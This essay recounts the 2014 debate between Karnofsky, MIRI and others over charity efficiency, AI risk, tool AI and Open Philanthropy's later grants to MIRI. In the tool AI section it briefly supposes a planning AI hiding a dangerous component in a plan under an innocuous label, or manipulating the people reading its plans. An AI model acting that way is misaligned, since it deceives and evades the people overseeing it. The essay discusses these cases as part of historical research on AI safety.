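Karnofsky's suspicion came from experience. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) compares charity to a financial market, in which professionals spot good opportunities so quickly that outsiders rarely beat them. In charity, people gain recognition and pride from doing good, and some look for what others have neglected. A newcomer should therefore expect the easiest opportunities to be taken. Karnofsky treated efficiency as a matter of degree and had raised his estimate of it since founding GiveWell.

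In 2012, GiveWell became interested in meta-research, the study of how to make research more reliable. It could find no major foundation working on it at first, but found several major funders when it looked further. Karnofsky also found that tens of millions of dollars were going into detecting asteroids, although people had told him that donors neglected far-fetched catastrophes. The Sloan Foundation had run a programme on biological threats for several years. It reported closing the programme after US government spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010.

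In the emails, Karnofsky adds two examples: aid that pays for results, and the mismatch between the diseases that get the most American research money and those that do the most harm. Each time, he was excited by an idea that nobody seemed to be working on. After refining it and talking to more people, he learned that the people one would expect to work on it were already working on a smarter version. He had missed it because they described it in very different language.

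Karnofsky did not conclude that problems receive resources in proportion to their importance. He often found a few good people whom the world was ignoring, and in many cases he thought he might have new insights if he joined them. He was arguing against starting a charity just because no one seems, at first glance, to be working on a problem. The charitable market may look almost perfectly efficient to someone who knows little and not efficient at all to the world's leading expert. In *How efficient is the charitable market*, Muehlhauser had tried to correct a common misreading among effective altruists, who thought Karnofsky had shown charity to be an efficient market.

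Brian Tomasik, a commenter on GiveWell's post, objected that people disagree about what counts as good, so donors with unusual values should find more good opportunities that others have neglected. This applies to donors who give the distant future far more weight than most people do. Karnofsky agreed that such donors would see a less efficient market. But he added that if their unusual values are the only explanation for why everyone else ignores a wonderful opportunity, they have some reason to doubt those values.

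### The get-rich-quick comparison

Karnofsky thought that even a detailed argument for an unusual cause should not persuade a donor who has little time to check it. He compared the claims in the Sequences to a get-rich-quick scheme, because they recommend something an altruist would find incredibly exciting and the person recommending it benefits. People sensibly reject such a scheme without finding the flaw, because most are nonsense and nobody they trust endorses it. Karnofsky did not suspect deliberate fraud. He thought it more likely that the person making the claims was articulate, had fooled himself and wanted to be a hero, but said the effect could be the same.

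He accepted that deep study might show a scheme works, and he thought it perfectly reasonable to read the Sequences, become intrigued and investigate further. He thought much of the disagreement was about whom to trust. MIRI's fans thought the smartest people they knew agreed with MIRI, whereas most of the people he had met who agreed with it seemed unreasonable to him. He had deliberately limited his contact with them and recognised that this made the difference harder to overcome.

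Yudkowsky answered that his essays might legitimately convince reasonable people that he was, at worst, a reasonable person who had made reasonable mistakes. He said anyone could see that no other visible group was trying to handle the problem. He added that many people had for decades taken seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, and that smart people should not avoid an argument just because it combines strong pieces in a new way. He suspected that Karnofsky trusted his own sense of absurdity too much and assumed that anyone who did not share it must be "dysfunctional".

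Karnofsky replied that most of the Sequences are about rationality and contain little about the actual state of the world. He also denied that anyone could simply see that nobody else was working on the problem, since he had made such judgments himself several times and been wrong.

His comparison is a good guide for a donor who has only an evening to spend on the question. It does not show that MIRI was wrong, because a donor who followed it would also reject a true claim that was exciting and benefited the people making it.

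### Whether ordinary good works help the long run

Karnofsky also thought that ordinary good works might be a good way to help the far future. At the January meeting recorded by Muehlhauser and colleagues, he argued that people have a bad record of predicting where civilisation is going but a good record of improving it by doing good. He was looking for unusually good opportunities of any kind, because one of them might, like the steam engine, change civilisation in ways its builders did not foresee.

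He had made a similar case in August 2013 in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, where he compared the donor to a scientist choosing among problems that could all be important. If the scientist has a really good idea for solving one of them, he argued, that should probably outweigh a rough guess about which will matter most in a thousand years. Robert Wiblin replied that choosing the right question matters more than working on what one is good at. He also thought that fewer problems were so hard to compare in importance.

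Karnofsky thought AMF might make the world slightly more robust to catastrophe, according to MIRI's summary of the January meeting, but he did not claim that bed nets would do much for the far future. He also thought AMF would be a good choice if people cannot identify the main risks at all, and that supporting it had helped GiveWell become influential. Muehlhauser said that if AMF ever mattered to the galaxy, it would be because it had helped GiveWell, and Karnofsky said this was part of his view.

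Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed that a richer world does more good things, but they feared it might also build dangerous AI sooner. They thought many people could work on AGI in parallel, whereas Friendly AI (FAI) depended on a long series of insights, each building on the last. Extra money and people would therefore speed up AGI more than FAI. Yudkowsky had set out this worry in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He would prefer a world in which the deadline was 2055 instead of 2035, though he did not propose deliberately slowing the economy.

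In the comments, Wei Dai illustrated a related worry with made-up numbers. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 units and gets 1 a year. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If work on both grows by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, about 100 of Friendly AI's 2,000 units are done by then, but growth leaves about 65 fewer years for something to change the ratio between the two kinds of work. The worry applies even if safety research is no harder to do in parallel than other AI research.

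Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, objected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many separate claims to describe the main effect of growth. He also argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do more than it speeds up accidents and conflicts, so growth should help as long as people are trying to do good.

At the January meeting Karnofsky compared growth to a giant wave that is very good and needs pushing. He said MIRI was worried about the wave because it was also pushing one particular fish. He thought MIRI might be right about the fish's importance, but he was less confident of it. In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* (2013), he had argued that technology creates dangers but later progress can reduce them, and that faster growth shortens the time in between. He allowed that slower growth could be safer if people had identified a risk in advance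 and had a promising plan to avert it, but he knew of no compelling example. MIRI thought AI was one. Karnofsky agreed that if MIRI was right about this, it made sense to want more time, so this part of the dispute depends largely on how good MIRI's plan was.

Yudkowsky had another objection, which did not depend on MIRI having a plan. He thought that society invests in prevention only after a large enough accident, and that the research then takes time. If biotechnology advances slowly, the first uncontrolled virus made by ten people in a basement may do little enough damage to serve as a warning. If it advances quickly, the first accident will be worse and there will be less time before the next. He thought this was true of catastrophic risks in general. His objection is a serious challenge to Karnofsky's argument, which assumes that protection improves along with the danger. Karnofsky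 said he would think about it. He pointed out that people were already trying to build defences against engineered diseases although no such accident had happened, and argued that a richer and more peaceful world would cope better.

The MIRI side was far from certain that growth was harmful. MIRI's summary says they were "much, much less sure of the sign" of growth's effect than of the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he felt "a bit unsure and non-virtuous" for even thinking of calling growth bad.

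The worry about speeding up AI may not apply to bed nets. A reader of GiveWell's blog commented that GiveWell's recommendations move money from the rich economies that do most research to economies that do none, and so probably slow technology down. If that is right, AMF is a poor example of growth that speeds up AI, but it is also unlikely to lead to a major invention like the steam engine.

### Where Yudkowsky located the disagreement

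After Karnofsky explained that he was talking about what an uninformed donor should do, Yudkowsky summed up their differences in three parts.

| Yudkowsky's view of himself | His view of Karnofsky | Karnofsky's response |
|---|---|---|
| AMF is obviously not the best choice for the far future, and donors should keep looking because better candidates seem findable | AMF may well be the right choice this year for an underinformed stockbroker who cares only about the far future | Accurate; whether better candidates are findable is the key disagreement |
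| Simple arguments make Friendly AI work a plausible candidate, and people may take them at face value while they examine the objections | The arguments all seem "really iffy" | Accurate; he added the get-rich-quick comparison to explain why |
| It makes sense to fund an unpolished organisation if nobody else is attempting the most important task | MIRI is one of many charities trying to do important things, so donors should compare how solid and well run they are | He agreed with the principle but not that MIRI's situation had been shown to fit it |

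On the third part, Karnofsky also agreed that AMF was unlikely to solve the problems Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky had said that the planet was obviously on fire and that only a handful of charities were trying to put the fire out. Karnofsky called this "quite a claim" and did not think the Sequences alone should convince a rational reader of it.

Karnofsky thought his position was hard to dispute when applied to a finance or software professional with two hours a year to decide where to give, or to GiveWell in 2009. He acknowledged that it was more contentious when applied to someone who had read half of the Sequences, or to his own donation in 2013. His argument was only about where to give that year, and he wrote that he "can and should be learning more about AI and x-risk".

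## Whether AI risk and MIRI deserved support, and how Karnofsky's view changed by 2016

In the February emails, Karnofsky separated three hypotheses that might justify MIRI's work, and he was less confident in each than in the one before.

- AGI may arrive within 50 years. Karnofsky accepted this, as Muehlhauser did.
- AGI may arrive within 50 years and will transform the world when it does. He found this "far more suspect" because of how similar predictions had turned out. But he thought MIRI was right to explore it, and that he would probably come to see it as a good basis for philanthropy.
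- MIRI knows precisely what the risks will be and what skills people will need to deal with them. He thought MIRI was on its "shakiest ground" here.

A donor can therefore believe that AI will transform the world and still have no reason to choose MIRI. Few people believed that AI would transform the world, so Karnofsky advised MIRI to put more effort into that general claim and less into its own account of the problem.

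Yudkowsky divided the question differently. He claimed that an intelligence explosion is coming and will kill everyone if people get it wrong, that the world is not on track to handle it, and that MIRI is relevant to fixing this. As far as he could tell, the impressive people Karnofsky had consulted mainly disputed the claim that the world is not on track. He thought they disputed it because they did not understand why Friendly AI is hard and assumed that a fairly straightforward effort would be enough.

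The October 2013 meeting partly supports this diagnosis. In the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, Amodei agrees that an AI could in principle care only about making paperclips. But according to MIRI's summary, he and Steinhardt found it implausible that an AI would pursue smiling faces instead of happiness and fill the universe with them, which was one of Yudkowsky's main examples. They also doubted that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky said, but they had heard his reasons at length.

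### What the experts' silence proved

Karnofsky considered expert endorsement one of the best ways to judge a long technical argument without time to study it. MIRI had been around for years, was well known, and made claims that would be hugely important if true, so he thought impressive people would have endorsed it by then if it was right. He counted their silence as evidence against it. When he began meeting such people through GiveWell, they told him the arguments were wrong.

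How much the experts' silence counts against the argument depends on how many of them have studied it. Suppose an expert who studies the argument has an 80% chance of endorsing it if it is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If every expert has studied it, any one expert's silence is 4.5 times as likely if the argument is wrong (90% against 20%). If only one in twenty has studied it, silence is about 1.04 times as likely if the argument is wrong (99.5% against 96%), which is almost no evidence.

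Muehlhauser thought that hardly any had looked, and he put much of the blame on MIRI. He listed five quick tests that outsiders use because they cannot spend 5,000 hours on the subject:

1. Do accomplished academics in AI or technology forecasting seem to agree with MIRI?
2. Do its researchers have normal credentials in those fields?
3. Do even the most capable people have a record of working out the kind of thing MIRI claims to have worked out?
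4. Does MIRI submit its arguments to peer review?
5. Does it know why accomplished academics disagree, present their arguments fairly, and show why its own position is better?

He thought the answer to all five was "Mostly, no", so outsiders had little reason to believe Yudkowsky. But experts' snap judgements about a subject they had not studied gave Yudkowsky little reason to change his mind. In the resulting vicious circle, academics did not take MIRI seriously enough to examine its arguments, so MIRI could not learn from them what it had missed. Muehlhauser thought this was fixable and meant to fix it himself while Yudkowsky did research.

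Karnofsky agreed with nearly all of this, but saw it more as a way for MIRI to learn than as a public relations problem. As an example, Muehlhauser said he was interviewing Gerwin Klein, who had worked on seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness. Klein had just taught him that probabilistic methods of proof were further along than he had realised.

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky would care less about endorsements if he had a lower opinion of universities. He wanted Karnofsky to judge MIRI by the content of its work, such as a paper on robust cooperation that nobody had got around to submitting for publication. Karnofsky replied that much of academia was dysfunctional and that publishing the paper would not affect his view. But he thought academia also contained some very smart people, and that MIRI should have won them over by then if it was right.

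### What Karnofsky meant by tool AI

Yudkowsky also told Karnofsky that nobody else took tool AI, his "knockdown objection", seriously. Karnofsky answered that many people did, and that he had meant it as an example of how badly MIRI was formulating the problem, not as a knockdown objection. Replies from MIRI's supporters had made him more doubtful, because some confused a tool with an "oracle", an AI that answers questions, or denied there was any distinction.

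His model was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. A much more capable system might display a plan for curing a disease in the same way, along with what it expects to happen at each step. In October, Yudkowsky objected that such a system is already pursuing goals when it plans, and that people would follow its advice without understanding it. The system might design a facility to cure malaria and include a small, dangerous AI under the label "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought that people could catch this by having the system print what it expected to happen with and without that part.

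Karnofsky said he wanted MIRI to examine the possibility of building an AI this way, but was not proposing that anyone do it. He acknowledged a good argument against it. The plan might be too complicated for people to read, and any system clever enough to explain it might also be clever enough to manipulate them. Amodei said the "linchpin" of the dispute was how easy it is to see what an AI is doing internally. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, this would be why.

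Karnofsky's later account makes tool AI sound more important to him than his 2014 reply does. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he writes that in 2012 he thought experts must have a strong argument against MIRI, and tool AI was his best guess at what it was. By 2016 he was less hopeful about tool AI. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers.

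### Whom MIRI should recruit, and when

Three of the October disputes bear on whether to fund MIRI. One was whether it should recruit mathematicians or AI researchers. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues. Muehlhauser thought technical research attracted the cleverest people and was the best way to interest academics. He explained in the emails that by "mathematicians" he meant anyone who could invent new mathematics quickly, and that computer scientists made up about a third of those at MIRI's workshops. He was also approaching engineers who already worked on safety, but he needed new mathematics to show them what long-term safety research might look like.

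Karnofsky had a point about MIRI's distance from the field. In October, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky was distinguishing older networks from newer "deep belief" networks, which Steinhardt called a rebranding. Systems descended from these networks have since dominated AI.

They also disagreed about whether academics could do the work. Karnofsky thought academics lacked only "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem by its importance, and that many would do the work well if MIRI could interest them for some other reason. Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too. To him, people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not seem to attack their own ideas the way computer security experts do. He expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before he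 could hand it to anyone else. Amodei thought a clear description in English and a reason to care would be enough to hand it over.

Amodei made the best objection to Yudkowsky's view. All of Yudkowsky's evidence that others lacked the necessary skills came from Friendly AI, a field that barely existed and that few people took seriously. Amodei asked for an example outside that field of such a skill that Yudkowsky had and others lacked, but Yudkowsky did not give one. He said he was reporting what he saw and had no firm theory of why other people failed.

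Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed a whole academic field the way string theory has one. Yudkowsky would have liked this too, but could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky and Amodei were more hopeful that people would cooperate once they recognised a danger. Amodei believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

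The remaining dispute was about timing. Karnofsky expected researchers to solve the hardest problems later, when they had AI systems to experiment on and tool-like AI to help them. He thought the work was nearly hopeless without such tools and might be "almost impossibly hard" even with them. Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be too little time, and doubted that an AI could be both very helpful with these problems and safe. If Karnofsky was right, MIRI's research was premature, but efforts to get AI researchers interested in the problem were still worth funding.

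### What Karnofsky had already conceded

By early 2014 the two sides were closer than the tone of the emails suggests. In the January transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky calls existential risks a "great opportunity" and says there is "not nearly enough funding there". He had also said that Good Ventures had more than enough money to start. In the emails, he guesses that MIRI is "onto something important that calls for at least some sort of action".

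Karnofsky no longer thought of MIRI as a group that had invented a problem and started work on it without consulting anyone. He saw that Muehlhauser was looking for experts and that MIRI had more technical talent than he had thought. Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky had chosen poverty charities because they were photogenic and that strange causes scared him off. Karnofsky replied that MIRI was nowhere near too strange for him, and that he would very probably end up promoting it or "something at least as weird".

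However, Karnofsky also said in January that AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". This is compatible with his concessions, since someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of going well may still want to spend money on reducing the 5% risk that it goes badly. But Yudkowsky thought disaster more likely than not. He asked whether their different views of how AI would develop fully explained their disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible.

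### From the interviews to Puerto Rico

In January 2014, GiveWell began a brief investigation of AI risk. On 28 February, a week after MIRI published the emails, Steinhardt and GiveWell's Alexander Berger interviewed Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell expects AI's effects to be good on balance, but he considers them very uncertain and says the risks need attention now.

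Russell also explained why his colleagues gave the risks so little attention. They associated the subject with science fiction, took warnings as attacks on their field, and were busy with more immediate problems. None of these reasons is an argument that the risk is small, though Russell also mentioned a panel of the main American AI association that had concluded the technology was too distant to worry about. He advised a centre on existential risk at Cambridge, so he was not a typical researcher, but he was well placed to describe the field. He thought it lacked a technical framework for studying the risks and suggested a retreat of about a dozen researchers to start developing one.

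Karnofsky was hearing similar things from people he had met since moving to San Francisco in 2013. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to find out whether researchers had good reason to be inactive. He guessed that they did not.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year, and Karnofsky describes its reception as the most dramatic reason for his change of view. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received much favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning the problem of giving AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read made an argument like his own about tools.

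GiveWell paused its investigation to wait for a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks. Karnofsky recognised that the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But he had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't sharing, and the reports he heard convinced him that these did not exist.

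This inference was reasonable but limited. Researchers had had a good opportunity to refute the case for AI risk and had not done so, which removes an objection but does not show that the case is right. Karnofsky then worried that the same events had also convinced other donors, and that the cause was no longer neglected. During 2015, Open Philanthropy helped fund the institute's research grants and commissioned a survey of the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. In early 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

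### How far he thought he had been mistaken

Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that he had gone from a "skeptic" to an "advocate" of work on AI risk and of effective altruism organisations. He now believed that no field had the relevant expertise. In the longer document, he added that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

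He had also become less sceptical of plans that cannot be tested and corrected along the way. He had read about philanthropists and thinkers who did a great deal of good mainly by reasoning, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued early for women's rights and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky tried to allow for successes being remembered more than failures, but he had not studied the question systematically. He now shared a house with Beckstead, and thought his friends had influenced him, though only slightly.

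In the later Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky cited the January 2014 meeting as one of the conversations that showed him MIRI's leading staff did not rely on tiny probabilities. They expected to give positive arguments for a probability of at least 1% or 10%. He also still endorsed most of his defence there of people who care about future generations and give to GiveWell's top charities.

Karnofsky distinguished being wrong from being "mistaken", by which he meant roughly that he could easily have changed his mind sooner or had held his views for bad reasons. He did not think he had been mistaken, because he had understood the arguments, considered whether he was being stubborn, and needed new evidence to change his mind. But he admitted that he had no good way to judge this, and that others had learned more with a similar amount of effort.

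Karnofsky is probably too easy on himself about the experts. He could have tested his main assumption in 2012 by asking a few AI researchers whether they had studied MIRI's arguments and what was wrong with them. GiveWell started doing this in 2014, and he needed only a few months to form a new guess. He did draw a similar lesson, resolving to investigate strange but important ideas sooner and to be less ready to treat a lack of endorsements as a refutation.

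### The grants to MIRI

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk but not about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and Open Philanthropy made it despite "strong reservations".

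Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, reviewed four of the results, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The advisers judged that the five results together were about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

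Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people working on AI safety, and wanted to recognise MIRI for writing about value alignment since 2001. But it believed MIRI's way of communicating had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

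MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. The reviews also show how hard it was for MIRI to satisfy a funder who relied on outside experts.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the next, much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, which was intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then funded other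 groups working on AI.

Its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Karnofsky had asked for a less uncertain argument in 2014. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

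### How the expectations of 2014 turned out

At the end of the emails, Muehlhauser predicted that after 1,000 hours of investigation Karnofsky would see AI and biosecurity as bigger problems than asteroids, climate change and nuclear security. Open Philanthropy's later choices largely fit this prediction. By 2016 it had chosen both as focus areas, and in 2025 the page on its website with Karnofsky's post still listed them as the only two specific dangers under global catastrophic risks. But these choices don't prove that Karnofsky saw the other problems as smaller, because a funder may also pass over a serious danger that others already pay to reduce.

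Karnofsky had guessed that MIRI was missing some relevant experts who were extremely hard to find, and that they worked at DARPA, elsewhere in the Defense Department, or at Google. He thought these were the American organisations most likely to build AGI. By 2016 he no longer believed that any field had such experts. His guess about who would build AGI has been more accurate. Google is one of the three leading developers, but DARPA is not, and the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not exist in 2014.

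Amodei is now Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell in 2015 and later directed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance. Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing AI more capable than people.

MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Karnofsky had advised it ten years earlier to concentrate on the general case for taking AI seriously, because he doubted MIRI's account of the technical problem. MIRI instead changed course because it had come to think that research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time.
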